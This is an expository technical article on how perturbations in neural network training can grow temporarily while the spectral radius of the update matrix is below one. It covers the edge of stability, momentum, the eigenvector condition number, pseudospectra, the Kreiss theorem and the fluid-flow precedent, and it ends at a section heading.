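# Non-normal amplification in training dynamics: how perturbations can grow while the spectral radius is below one

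## Background: the update matrix and the eigenvalue test for stability

Non-normal amplification is the temporary growth of small disturbances in a system where every disturbance eventually dies out. Researchers in fluid mechanics and numerical analysis know the effect well. Ghosh (2026), in *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics*, proposed that it also affects neural network training, where the loss (a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are) sometimes jumps and then comes back down. The standard test for stable training uses the eigenvalues of one matrix, which govern how a disturbance behaves in the long run, but the disturbance can grow considerably before it dies out.

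### A training step as a map

A neural network computes its outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Write them all as one vector θ, and the loss as a function L(θ). An optimiser is a rule that changes θ step by step so as to lower the loss. The simplest one, gradient descent, uses the gradient ∇L(θ), the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so each step moves a little way in the opposite direction:

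θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

η is the step size, or learning rate. Full-batch training computes the gradient from the whole training set, so the update rule is deterministic and training applies the same map at every step. Most practical training uses a random batch of examples at each step, so the map varies.

Now run two copies of the training side by side, with parameters that differ by a tiny vector δ. Do the copies drift apart or come together? To first order, the gradient at θ + δ is ∇L(θ) + Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each entry of H gives the rate at which one slope changes as one parameter moves. Subtract one copy's update from the other's, and the gradient they have in common cancels:

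δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηH) δₜ

Here I is the identity matrix. The matrix J = I − ηH is the update matrix of gradient descent, and the linearised dynamics consist of repeated multiplication by update matrices. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the same approximation for a single run, where the formula keeps a constant term −η∇L. That term moves the run but does not affect the gap between two copies.

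H is constant on a quadratic loss, so the approximation is exact. On a real network's loss, H changes as θ moves, so each training step multiplies the perturbation by a slightly different J.

### Why the eigenvalue test is exact for gradient descent

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. The Hessian is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, and every symmetric matrix has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue λ of the Hessian is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector, so a large λ means a narrow valley with steep walls. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is called the sharpness.

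The update matrix J = I − ηH has the same eigenvectors as H, with eigenvalues 1 − ηλ. Any perturbation can therefore be split into components along these eigenvectors, and each component evolves independently, multiplied by 1 − ηλ at every step and by (1 − ηλ)ᵗ over t steps. Goh (2017), in *Why Momentum Really Works*, uses this to write gradient descent on a quadratic in closed form. Each direction's contribution to the excess loss is multiplied by (1 − ηλ)² at every step.

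Two more definitions turn this into a test. The norm of a vector, ‖δ‖, is its ordinary length, and the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. The spectral radius ρ(J) is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of J. Since the eigenvectors are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem applies: the squared length of δ is the sum of its squared components. Multiplication by J scales no component by more than ρ(J), and therefore

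‖Jδ‖ ≤ ρ(J) ‖δ‖

For plain gradient descent, every perturbation shrinks at every step if the spectral radius is below one, and some perturbation grows without limit if it is above one. The only other case is the borderline at exactly one. The spectral radius therefore describes the first step as well as it describes long-run behavior.

The condition |1 − ηλ| < 1 holds when λ lies between 0 and 2/η. When ηλ is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the valley floor and lands on the opposite wall, lower than it started. When ηλ exceeds 2, each step lands higher than it started, so the overshoots grow.

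*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the stability limit on curvature, 2/η, using a quadratic with curvatures 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the limit is about 22.2, which is above both curvatures. Each step multiplies the two components by −0.8 and 0.91 respectively, so after twenty steps about 1% of the first and 15% of the second remain. At η = 0.11 the limit drops to about 18.2. The component with curvature 1 still converges, slightly faster than before, but the factor for the component with curvature 20 is now −1.2, and after twenty steps that component is 38 times its original size.

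The factor also exceeds one when a curvature is negative, meaning that the loss bends downwards along that direction. The factor is then 1 + η|λ|, so smaller steps slow the growth but cannot stop it. Negative curvature is normal in large networks. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports persistent negative curvature in every run during the main training phase of language models with up to 787 million parameters. The quadratic approximation predicted divergence at any step size, but the real runs stayed stable. So "spectral radius below one" is rarely true of a whole network, and the phrase usually describes only the directions of positive curvature.

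Negative curvature can also make a perturbation grow while the loss falls. Bai and colleagues prove that, whatever the loss's overall shape, a gradient step strictly lowers the loss if the gradient is not zero and the largest curvature stays below 2/η along the whole line between the old and new points. The theorem puts no condition on negative curvature. Two copies of a run can move down opposite sides of a ridge, getting farther apart at every step while both lower their loss.

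### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent usually does not keep the sharpness safely below 2/η, even when training succeeds. In one experiment, they trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 examples from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, with η = 0.01, so the limit was 200. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 200. The parameters then began to swing along the sharpest direction, more widely each time, as the linearised dynamics predict, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked.

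Under the quadratic approximation, training should then have diverged. Instead, the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, and the loss rose and fell over short stretches but kept falling over long ones. They called this regime the edge of stability and found it across many architectures. Avoiding it requires many more steps. For one standard image network, a step size small enough to stay under the limit throughout would have needed at least 16,622 steps, while η = 0.16 needed 329.

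Damian and colleagues explained in 2023 why the run does not diverge, using one more term in the expansion of the loss. When the parameters are a distance x from the valley floor along the sharpest direction, the gradient contains an extra term, ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness. Because x² is positive on both sides of the valley, this term moves the parameters towards lower sharpness on every step. Wider swings therefore reduce the curvature that drives them. The sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings shrink, the sharpness climbs again, and the cycle repeats.

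*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) built on this by following the average of the swings instead of each one. Its "central flow" is a smooth path that descends the loss while a second force, proportional to the average of x², holds the sharpness at the limit. When a single direction is at the limit and the sharpness would otherwise keep rising, only one value of this force exactly offsets the rise. The derivation is informal, but the flow closely tracked real training runs, including a vision transformer that reached its limit near step 2,900.

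*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) describes a very steep valley with a weak slope along its floor, where the central flow emerges as the limit of gradient descent. If ε is the small ratio between the slope and the steepness, the swings happen from one step to the next, the cycle of sharpening and correction takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε. Berthier presents the result as a well-supported conjecture because the method does not bound the error. A newer paper, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026), derives the central flow and a competing model, rod flow, from a single function of two consecutive parameter vectors. Rod flow averages over only the step-to-step swings, so it retains the slower cycle. The paper also extends the central flow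 to momentum and Adam, the optimisers most people use.

The regime is common but not universal. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small image networks with ten optimisers over a very wide range of step sizes. At the low end of that range, the sharpness fell from its starting value and never came near the limit. In language-model training, Cai and colleagues found the edge of stability at most of their checkpoints, but it disappeared once the step size became small enough or when the batches were small.

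The swings grow because an eigenvalue of J has fallen below −1, which puts the spectral radius above one, so the eigenvalue test detects this instability. J is symmetric throughout, and therefore normal, so a loss spike in plain gradient descent has a good explanation that doesn't involve non-normality. Anyone who attributes spikes under other optimisers to non-normal amplification has to show that this explanation is inadequate there.

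### Optimisers with memory

Plain gradient descent forgets everything except θ. Most optimisers in use do not. Gradient descent with momentum keeps a second vector v, the velocity, which is a decaying sum of past gradients:

vₜ₊₁ = βvₜ + ∇L(θₜ)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηvₜ₊₁

The momentum parameter β lies between 0 and 1, and 0.9 is a typical value. At β = 0 the rule reduces to gradient descent. For any larger β, the next step depends on the velocity v as well as θ, so two runs at the same θ with different velocities move to different points. The optimiser's state is therefore the pair (θ, v), which has twice as many numbers as θ, and a perturbation has a parameter part and a velocity part.

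Linearising works as before. The Hessian's eigenvectors still separate the problem into independent directions, but each direction now has two coordinates in place of one. For a direction with curvature λ, the update matrix acting on (δθ, δv) is

```
J = |  1 − ηλ    −ηβ  |
    |    λ         β  |
```

The top row describes the new parameter perturbation and the bottom row the new velocity perturbation. For positive curvature, the off-diagonal entries, −ηβ and λ, have opposite signs, so the matrix is not symmetric. Grosse (2022) notes in *Lecture 9* that a non-symmetric matrix can have complex eigenvalues, which produce spiralling motion, or repeated ones. Its eigenvectors also need not be perpendicular. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of that parameter's gradients, which can make the matrix non-symmetric even without a velocity.

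For any fixed matrix, symmetric or not, a spectral radius below one guarantees that all perturbations eventually shrink to zero. For momentum, this condition gives a separate curvature limit, (2 + 2β)/η. When the matrix is non-normal, the argument from Pythagoras no longer applies, so perturbations are not guaranteed to shrink from the first step on. Ghosh writes that for such a matrix a spectral radius below one is necessary but not sufficient for perturbations to decay, which is correct for decay at every step but wrong for eventual decay.

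With the earlier values λ = 20 and η = 0.09, and now β = 0.9, both eigenvalues have absolute value √0.9, about 0.949, so in the long run perturbations shrink by roughly 5% per step. But after one step, a perturbation of 1 in the parameter and 0 in the velocity becomes −0.8 in the parameter and 20 in the velocity, which increases its length about twentyfold.

There are two reasons to interpret this jump cautiously. First, part of it comes from the choice of units. Grosse includes the step size in the definition of velocity, which gives the same sequence of parameters and the same eigenvalues. In those units, the perturbation after one step is (−0.8, −1.8), and its length has not quite doubled. Second, the loss depends only on the parameters. Along this direction, the excess loss is proportional to the square of the parameter's distance from the minimum, so if the perturbation is a displacement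 from the minimum, the excess loss fell by 36% in the same step that the state grew.

When an optimiser's eigenvalues all pass the test, we still need to find out how large a perturbation can become before the long-run decay takes over, and whether any of that growth would show in the loss.

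## Theorems: how a decaying system can grow first, and by how much

Over t steps, a fixed update matrix J multiplies a perturbation by Jᵗ, so the largest possible growth factor is the norm ‖Jᵗ‖. When the spectral radius of J is below one, this norm eventually goes to zero, but its path there depends on the eigenvectors. Several theorems bound how large it can become first. They assume that J is the same at every step, as it is on a quadratic loss.

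### How nearly parallel eigenvectors produce growth

A matrix is normal if it has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and non-normal otherwise. Equivalently, a real matrix J is normal exactly when JJᵀ = JᵀJ. Symmetric matrices are normal, but so are some non-symmetric ones, such as rotations, whose eigenvectors are complex but still perpendicular. For a normal matrix, the argument from Pythagoras holds, and ‖Jᵗ‖ equals ρ(J)ᵗ at every step.

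When two eigenvectors of a matrix point in almost the same direction, a short perturbation that points across them is the difference of two long vectors, one along each eigenvector, that almost cancel. Each step shrinks both long vectors, but if one shrinks faster, they stop cancelling. This leaves much of the slower-shrinking vector, which can be far longer than the original perturbation, though it eventually dies out too. The lecture notes *Hydrodynamic Stability* work this out in continuous time for decay rates ε and 2ε and eigenvectors about ε apart. The best starting perturbation grows to about 1/(4ε) times its original length, which increases without limit as ε approaches zero.

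The same thing happens in discrete steps with this matrix:

```
A = | 0.9    10  |
    |  0     0.8 |
```

The eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, 0.9 and 0.8, so the spectral radius is 0.9. The eigenvector for 0.9 is (1, 0) and the one for 0.8 is (1, −0.01), which puts them about 0.57 degrees apart. Take the perturbation (0, 1), which has length 1, and split it along the eigenvectors:

(0, 1) = 100 · (1, 0) − 100 · (1, −0.01)

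Each step multiplies the first piece by 0.9 and the second by 0.8. After t steps the perturbation is

100 · 0.9ᵗ · (1, 0) − 100 · 0.8ᵗ · (1, −0.01)

and its first coordinate is 100(0.9ᵗ − 0.8ᵗ), which is also the off-diagonal entry of Aᵗ. That entry is 10 after one step, 17 after two and 21.7 after three. It peaks at 26.9 at step 6, when the two long pieces have shrunk to about 53 and 26. The other entries of A⁶ are below one, so the norm of A⁶ is also about 26.9. The norm does not drop below one until step 44.

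The norm measures growth from the worst starting direction. In two dimensions this hardly matters, because any perturbation that starts more than four degrees from the first axis is longer after six steps. It matters a lot in a million dimensions, where a random perturbation of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.001 along any one direction. Even if that component grows 27-fold, it is still far shorter than the original perturbation.

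### The bound from the eigenvector condition number

Put the unit eigenvectors of J into the columns of a matrix V. The eigenvector condition number is

κ(V) = ‖V‖ · ‖V⁻¹‖

The condition number of the eigenvector matrix equals one for a normal matrix and rises as the eigenvectors get closer to parallel. For the matrix A it is about 200. Any nonzero multiple of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector, so by convention each is scaled to unit length. *Pseudospectra and the Behavior of Dynamical Systems* (Embree, 2011) cites a 1969 result that, for distinct eigenvalues, this scaling gives a condition number at most √n times the smallest possible, where n is the dimension. That factor is about 1.4 in two dimensions and 1,000 in a million dimensions. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the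 same convention, but for matrices that approximate how a signal passes from one layer of a network to the next, not how training moves from one step to the next.

κ(V) limits the growth, and the proof takes three lines. If Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, then J = VΛV⁻¹. In the product of t copies of J, every inner V⁻¹V cancels, which leaves Jᵗ = VΛᵗV⁻¹. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, and the norm of Λᵗ is ρ(J)ᵗ, so

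‖Jᵗ‖ ≤ κ(V) · ρ(J)ᵗ

At step 6 the bound on ‖Aᵗ‖ is 106, about four times the true value of 26.9. In the long run the bound is too high by a factor of two, because ‖Aᵗ‖ approaches 100 · 0.9ᵗ.

This is only an upper bound. A large κ(V) is compatible with growth but doesn't prove that any occurs. The following matrix has the same eigenvectors as A, and hence the same κ(V) of 200:

```
B = | 0.5    0.001   |
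    |  0     0.49999 |
```

Yet its norm is about 0.5005, so every perturbation loses almost half its length at each step. The two long pieces are still present, but they shrink at nearly the same rate, so they keep cancelling until both are negligible.

Ghosh derives the same bound but wrongly concludes from it that growth is possible if and only if κ(V) exceeds ρ(J)⁻ᵗ for some t ≥ 1. The "only if" half of this theorem is correct, but B is a counterexample to the "if" half. Its κ(V) is 200, which is greater than 1/0.5, yet no perturbation grows. The exact condition does not involve eigenvectors. Since ‖Jᵗ‖ ≤ ‖J‖ᵗ, some perturbation can grow if and only if ‖J‖ > 1, and the right perturbation then grows in the first step.

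The theorem also includes a timing formula, log κ(V) / log(1/ρ(J)) rounded up. Because κ(V)ρ(J)ᵗ falls as t increases, the formula gives the step at which the bound stops allowing growth, not the earliest step at which it allows growth, as Ghosh describes it. For A, the formula gives 51, while the growth starts at step 1 and is over by step 44. Ghosh's example, with κ(V) = 1,000 and a spectral radius of 0.99, gives roughly 700 steps. That is the longest the growth could last, and it doesn't predict how long the growth will last or provide 700 steps of advance warning.

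### Pseudospectra

Nearly parallel eigenvectors also make the eigenvalues sensitive to small changes in the matrix. Changing the zero in the lower left corner of A to 0.002 moves the eigenvalues from 0.9 and 0.8 to 1 and 0.7, which removes the guarantee of decay even though the change is tiny compared with A's entry of 10. If the eigenvectors were perpendicular, it would take a change of size 0.1. *Pseudospectra and Nonnormal Dynamical Systems* (Embree and Carden, 2012) calls the size of the smallest such change the distance to instability. For A, it is slightly under 0.002.

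The pseudospectrum shows how far the eigenvalues of J can move when J changes by a given amount. The ε-pseudospectrum is the set of all complex numbers that can become eigenvalues of J when a matrix of norm less than ε is added to it. Embree lists two equivalent definitions. A number z belongs to the set if some unit vector v is almost an eigenvector, with ‖Jv − zv‖ < ε. It also belongs if the norm of the resolvent, (zI − J)⁻¹, is greater than 1/ε. People compute with the resolvent definition.

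For a normal matrix, the ε-pseudospectrum consists of discs of radius ε around the eigenvalues. For a non-normal matrix it can reach much farther, but no farther than κ(V)ε from the nearest eigenvalue. This is the Bauer–Fike theorem, which Kim and colleagues prove and offer as a caveat to their own eigenvalue-based measure. When A changes by 0.002, the theorem allows the eigenvalues to move by up to 0.4, and the larger one moved by 0.1.

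An engineer who looks only at eigenvalues can make a system worse. Embree opens with a 55-variable model of flutter, a dangerous vibration, in a Boeing 767. The original system is unstable, and a redesign moves all its eigenvalues into the stable region. The redesigned system eventually decays, but Embree and Carden note that it has considerable transient growth first.

### The Kreiss theorem

A pseudospectrum that sticks out beyond the unit circle is proof of growth, which a large κ(V) is not. Let ρ_ε be the largest absolute value in the ε-pseudospectrum. Embree and Carden prove that, if the spectral radius is below one, the largest norm among the powers of J is at least (ρ_ε − 1)/ε for every ε. The Kreiss constant K is the best lower bound obtainable in this way, the largest value of (ρ_ε − 1)/ε over all ε. In terms of the resolvent,

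K = largest value of (|z| − 1) · ‖(zI − J)⁻¹‖ over all |z| > 1

For A, the ratio is largest near z = 1.141, which is 0.141 outside the unit circle. A change of about 0.0082 to the matrix is enough to put an eigenvalue there, so the ratio is 0.141/0.0082, or about 17.2.

The Kreiss theorem gives limits on both sides:

K ≤ largest ‖Jᵗ‖ over all t ≥ 0 ≤ e · n · K

where e is 2.718… and n is the dimension of the matrix. With n = 2, the upper limit for A is about 93, so the theorem places the peak between 17.2 and 93. The true peak is 26.9.

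The left-hand inequality is easy to prove. Let M be the largest norm of any power of J. For |z| > 1, the resolvent equals the series I/z + J/z² + J²/z³ + …. Each power has norm at most M, so summing the series shows that the resolvent's norm is at most M/(|z| − 1). Multiplying by |z| − 1 gives K ≤ M.

The right-hand inequality is harder to prove. Wegert and Trefethen (1994), in *From the Buffon Needle Problem to the Kreiss Matrix Theorem*, start from Cauchy's integral formula, which expresses Jᵗ as an integral of zᵗ times the resolvent around a circle that encloses the eigenvalues, here of radius 1 + 1/(t+1). For any two unit vectors u and w, q(z) = w*(zI − J)⁻¹u (the star marks the conjugate transpose) is a ratio of two polynomials in z of degree at most n. Integration by parts replaces q by its derivative, so the integral can be bounded using the length of the curve that q(z) traces as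 z goes once around the circle. Spijker proved in 1991 that this length is at most 2πn times the largest |q(z)| on the circle, which is at most (t+1)K by the definition of K. The powers of z contribute a factor of at most e, and the factors of 2π and t+1 cancel, which gives the bound e · n · K. The bound depends on the dimension n because a ratio of polynomials of degree n can wind around the origin up to n times.

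Kreiss published the original theorem in 1962 to determine when step-by-step numerical schemes for differential equations stay stable. His upper factor was far larger than the current e · n, and Wegert and Trefethen count nine successive versions from Kreiss to Spijker. Tadmor's 1981 version was the first with a factor proportional to n. The current factor cannot shrink further in general, because LeVeque and Trefethen built matrices for which the ratio of the peak to nK approaches e as n grows. Ghosh prints the upper limit as n · K, without the factor e, and those matrices violate it.

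Neither bound in the theorem determines the actual peak, and no formula that uses only the pseudospectra can. Embree and Carden report a 2007 theorem of Ransford that concerns any two sequences of target norms for the second through some finite power of a matrix. If both sequences obey the rule that the norm of a product cannot exceed the product of the norms, then there are two matrices with identical pseudospectra for every ε, one whose powers follow the first sequence and one whose powers follow the second.

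### Why the upper limit is of little use for a large network

The factor n has little effect in a 2 × 2 example but dominates the bound for a neural network. With momentum, a network with ten million parameters has n = 20 million, so e · n is about 54 million. Even if K were only 1.01, the theorem would still allow perturbations to grow 55-million-fold.

The theorem has to allow for large growth, because the powers of some large matrices grow enormously even when K is modest. Wegert and Trefethen left open in 1994 whether the factor could be much smaller for a fixed K, perhaps growing only like the logarithm of n. Later work ruled this out. *Operators with small Kreiss constants* (Chalmoukis, Tsikalas and Yakubovich, 2025) quotes a result of Nikolski that, for any fixed K above π + 1, some matrices of dimension n with a Kreiss constant no larger than K have powers whose norm reaches n^(1−2/K)/5.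 With K = 10 and n = one million, that is about 12,600. The same paper shows that even for K just above 1, the peak can outgrow any fixed power of log n. The growth is bounded independently of dimension only when K is exactly 1, in which case the norm never exceeds 2. These matrices are special constructions, so a real network with a small K may well have little growth, but a small K alone does not prove it.

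There are two ways to get a more useful limit. One is to restrict the number of steps. Spijker, Tracogna and Welfert (2003) state a second bound alongside the usual one:

‖Jᵗ‖ ≤ e · (t+1) · K

This bound follows from Cauchy's formula without the integration by parts. It does not contain n, so it is the same for a network of any size. Over the first 100 steps it limits growth to about 275K, which is still loose.

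The other is to use the structure of the matrix. If the matrix splits into small blocks along perpendicular directions, the Kreiss theorem applies to each block separately, with n equal to the block's size. For momentum on a quadratic loss, n = 2. Other kinds of structure can help too. *Inertia-Sensitive Kreiss Bounds for J-Selfadjoint Matrices* (2026) treats matrices that are symmetric with respect to a generalised squared length that can be negative (the J in the title denotes that quantity, not an update matrix). Such matrices need not be normal, and the paper's examples show that large growth can still occur.

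K is also hard to compute for a whole network. Embree and Carden estimate that the simplest method takes around n³ operations for each value of z, which is 10¹⁸ when n is a million. For large problems they recommend projecting the matrix onto a small subspace built from x, Jx, J²x and so on, which only requires multiplying vectors by J. Done properly, the projection gives a subset of the true pseudospectrum, so any protrusion it shows beyond the unit circle proves some growth. If it shows none, the true pseudospectrum may still have one that the subspace missed.

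### Defective matrices

When two eigenvalues coincide, their eigenvectors may coincide as well, which leaves too few eigenvectors to describe every perturbation. Such a matrix is defective, and physicists call the case an exceptional point. The simplest example has λ twice on the diagonal and a number c above it:

```
D = | λ   c |
    | 0   λ |
```

The off-diagonal entry of Dᵗ is c · t · λᵗ⁻¹. The factor t appears because a perturbation can cross from the second coordinate to the first at any one of t steps, and it is multiplied by λ at each of the others. The entry rises at first because the growth of t outweighs the decay of λᵗ⁻¹, and it falls once the decay is stronger. With λ = 0.9 and c = 10, the entry peaks at 38.7 at steps 9 and 10.

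κ(V) is infinite for a defective matrix, so the bound from the eigenvectors gives no information, although the growth is finite and quite ordinary. A slight change to D makes this clearer. Replace the lower 0.9 with 0.8999, and the matrix has two separate eigenvectors again, with κ(V) around 200,000. Its peak is still 38.7. Compared with A, κ(V) has risen a thousandfold and the growth by less than half. Someone who tracks κ(V) during training would therefore see a huge spike whenever two eigenvalues of the update matrix happened to pass close to each other and their eigenvectors merged, whether or not the possible growth had changed much.

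The eigenvalues of a defective matrix are especially sensitive to small changes in its entries. Changing the zero in D to a small number s moves both eigenvalues by √(cs). With c = 10, setting s to 0.001 moves one of them from 0.9 to 1. Embree and Carden show that when d eigenvectors merge, the ε-pseudospectrum behaves like a disc with a radius proportional to ε^(1/d), which is far larger than ε when ε is small.

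Longer chains can amplify a perturbation much more. Embree and Carden use a 20 × 20 matrix with 2s just above the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so every eigenvalue is zero. Each step moves a perturbation one place along the chain and doubles it, so after 19 steps it can be 2¹⁹, or 524,288, times its original length. At step 20 it moves off the end of the chain and is exactly zero.

Perturbations can also grow when a matrix is not close to defective. Embree complains that mathematicians' fixation on whether a matrix has a full set of eigenvectors has led them to overlook the many non-normal matrices that have one. A is such a matrix, with well-separated eigenvalues, and it still lets perturbations grow 27-fold.

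### Growth depends on what is measured

All these figures use the ordinary length of a vector, which treats one unit of the first coordinate as equal to one unit of the second. Different units give different figures, as with the velocity in momentum.

Measure the second coordinate of the example in units 100 times smaller. The same perturbation now has a second coordinate 100 times as large, and the matrix becomes

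```
A′ = | 0.9   0.1 |
     |  0    0.8 |
```

The eigenvalues and the sequence of states are the same. But the norm of A′ is about 0.92, so every perturbation loses at least 7% of its length at every step. The eigenvectors are now 45 degrees apart, and κ(V) has fallen from 200 to 2.4. The table tracks the length of the perturbation (0, 1) in both sets of units, relative to its initial length in each.

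| Step | Length, original units | Limit from κ(V), original units | Length, smaller units for the second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 1 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 180 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 21.7 | 146 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 26.9 | 106 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 24.1 | 70 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 11.0 | 24 | 0.11 |
| 44 | 0.96 | 1.9 | 0.01 |

The example generalizes. If a matrix J has a full set of eigenvectors and a spectral radius ρ(J) below one, there is a norm in which every perturbation shrinks from the first step. This norm is the length of the perturbation's vector of coefficients in the eigenvector basis, ‖x‖_V = ‖V⁻¹x‖, where the columns of V are the eigenvectors. One step multiplies each coefficient by its eigenvalue, so the norm is multiplied by at most ρ(J). A defective matrix has no eigenvector basis, but a change of coordinates can still make its off-diagonal entries arbitrarily small, which brings its norm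 arbitrarily close to its spectral radius.

This also explains κ(V), which is the largest factor that converting from ordinary length to the eigenvector norm and back can introduce. A perturbation that shrinks steadily in the eigenvector norm can therefore grow in ordinary length, but never by more than a factor of κ(V).

Transient growth depends on the choice of norm, but it is still real if some norm matters more than the others. Embree advises using the physically relevant norm, because the definition of normality itself depends on how one measures length and angle. In training, the loss is an obvious candidate. On a quadratic loss, a displacement δ of the parameters from the minimum raises the loss by ½δᵀHδ, and measuring the velocity in other units does not change that quantity. The distance that the parameters move is another candidate, because the quadratic approximation breaks down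 if they move far enough for the curvature to change. The eigenvector norm is useful for proofs but has no such meaning, and a perturbation can shrink in it while the loss rises.

A statement that perturbations grow by a factor of 27, or that an update matrix is highly non-normal, is incomplete unless it specifies which quantity grows.

### The precedent in fluid flow

In fluid mechanics, the eigenvalue test fails to predict when some smooth flows become turbulent. Smooth flows become turbulent as the Reynolds number rises, a quantity that increases with speed and decreases with viscosity. *Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues* (Trefethen, Trefethen and colleagues, 1993) studies two standard cases. For flow between two fixed plates, the eigenvalues predict stability up to a Reynolds number of 5,772, but turbulence appears in experiments from about 1,000. For flow between plates that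 slide past each other, the eigenvalues predict stability at every Reynolds number, but turbulence appears from about 350.

Trefethen and colleagues measured disturbances in the energy norm, the square root of the total squared velocity. The equations for small disturbances are very far from normal in this norm. A weak vortex aligned with the flow carries slow fluid into fast regions and fast fluid into slow ones, leaving long streaks with far more energy than the vortex had. Viscosity then damps the streaks.

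The paper reports amplification by factors of around 10⁵ while every eigenvector's contribution decays. That figure fits a flow disturbed continually at a steady frequency. For flow between fixed plates at a Reynolds number of 5,000, the paper's formulas give an amplification of about 83,000 under continual driving, but a single initial disturbance grows only about 70-fold. Only the 70-fold growth is comparable to the peak of ‖Jᵗ‖.

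The eigenvalues in this flow are as sensitive to small changes as those of A. At the same Reynolds number, a change of norm 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to the equations can make the flow unstable by the eigenvalue test. A change that small has to be exactly the right one, but about 90% of random changes with norm 10⁻³ had the same effect.

Trefethen and colleagues credit Gustavsson, Henningson and co-authors, and Butler and Farrell with discovering how large the growth can be. Trefethen (1999) traces the change of view to four papers published between 1988 and 1993, the last of which was by Trefethen and colleagues. Trefethen and Embree's *Spectra and Pseudospectra* (2005) collects the theory, with examples from many fields. Trefethen went further in *The physical meaning of nonsymmetric eigenvalue problems* (2021), arguing that in a sizeable share of applications the eigenvalues of non-symmetric problems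 don't have the meaning people attach to them.

Temporary growth ends in decay, so it can't explain turbulence by itself. Trefethen and colleagues therefore added a nonlinear term to a two-variable model. The term moves energy between the variables without changing the total. With the model's version of the Reynolds number set to 25, the linear part can amplify a disturbance at most 6.28-fold. Disturbances that start below a threshold of 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ die out, but larger ones grow to a size of about 1, more than two thousand times the threshold, because the nonlinear term keeps returning energy to the direction from which it can grow again. Each doubling of the Reynolds number cuts the threshold by a factor of eight. Trefethen and colleagues conjectured that real turbulence works in a corresponding way.

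Non-normal growth could destabilise training in the same way only if a nonlinear effect reinforced it. The best-understood nonlinear effect in training, the self-correction at the edge of stability, counteracts growth.

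## Exact calculation: momentum on a quadratic loss

Polyak introduced gradient descent with momentum, also called the heavy-ball method, in 1964. On a quadratic loss, its update matrix splits into one 2 × 2 block for each curvature, so we can calculate its transient growth exactly.

### One block for each curvature

Let xₜ be the signed distance from the minimum along one eigenvector of the Hessian, with curvature λ. The velocity satisfies ηvₜ = xₜ₋₁ − xₜ, so two successive positions carry the same information as a position and a velocity. Substituting this into the update rule gives

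xₜ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ) xₜ − βxₜ₋₁

The step size and the curvature enter only through their product, ηλ. *Transient growth of accelerated optimization algorithms* (Mohammadi, Samuelson and Jovanović, 2021) uses this pair of positions as the state. Both entries are distances, so there is no need to choose units for the velocity. The values of κ(V) below are computed with the same state.

Putting xₜ = μᵗ into the recursion gives a quadratic equation for the eigenvalues μ,

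μ² − (1 + β − ηλ)μ + β = 0

with solutions

μ = ½ [ (1 + β − ηλ) ± √((1 + β − ηλ)² − 4β) ]

The product of the two eigenvalues is always β. If the expression under the root is negative, they are complex conjugates with absolute value √β. The error then oscillates inside an envelope that shrinks by a factor of √β per step, whatever the curvature. (A footnote in *Why Momentum Really Works* gives the absolute value as 2√β, which omits the factor of one half.)

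If the expression under the root is zero, the two eigenvalues coincide. The eigenvector for μ is (μ, 1), so the eigenvectors merge as well and the block is defective. This happens at two curvatures:

ηλ = (1 − √β)² and ηλ = (1 + √β)²

Below the lower threshold, both eigenvalues are real and positive, and the motion is overdamped. *Adaptive Memory Momentum via a Model-Based Framework for Deep Learning Optimization* (2025) proves that in this regime a version of heavy ball that averages gradients moves steadily towards the minimum without crossing it. Above the upper threshold, both eigenvalues are real and negative, so the error eventually changes sign at every step. As the curvature rises, one eigenvalue moves towards −1. Substituting μ = −1 into the quadratic equation shows that it gets there at ηλ = 2 + 2β, so the stability limit is λ = 2(1 + β)/η. *Asymptotic stability properties and a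 priori bounds for Adam* (2025) derives the same stability region from the spectral radius.

The larger curvature at which the eigenvectors merge is just below the stability limit. The difference in ηλ is 2 + 2β − (1 + √β)², which simplifies to (1 − √β)². At β = 0.9, the eigenvectors merge at ηλ = 0.0026 and ηλ = 3.7974, and the stability limit is 3.8.

Changing to coordinates along the Hessian's eigenvectors is a rotation, which preserves lengths, so the norm of Jᵗ for the whole network is the largest norm among the blocks. κ(V) is also the largest value among the blocks, but this needs a separate argument, because one block could have the largest ‖V‖ and another the largest ‖V⁻¹‖. Let c be the absolute value of the inner product of a block's two unit eigenvectors. Then ‖V‖ = √(1 + c) and ‖V⁻¹‖ = 1/√(1 − c) for that block. Both increase with c, so the block with the most nearly parallel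 eigenvectors has the largest value of each, and κ(V) for the whole network is that block's √((1 + c)/(1 − c)).

A single curvature close to a merging value is therefore enough to make κ(V) very large, even in a network with millions of parameters. At β = 0.9, the lower merging value is so small that a network with many nearly flat directions may well have a curvature close to it.

### Starting from rest with β = 0.9

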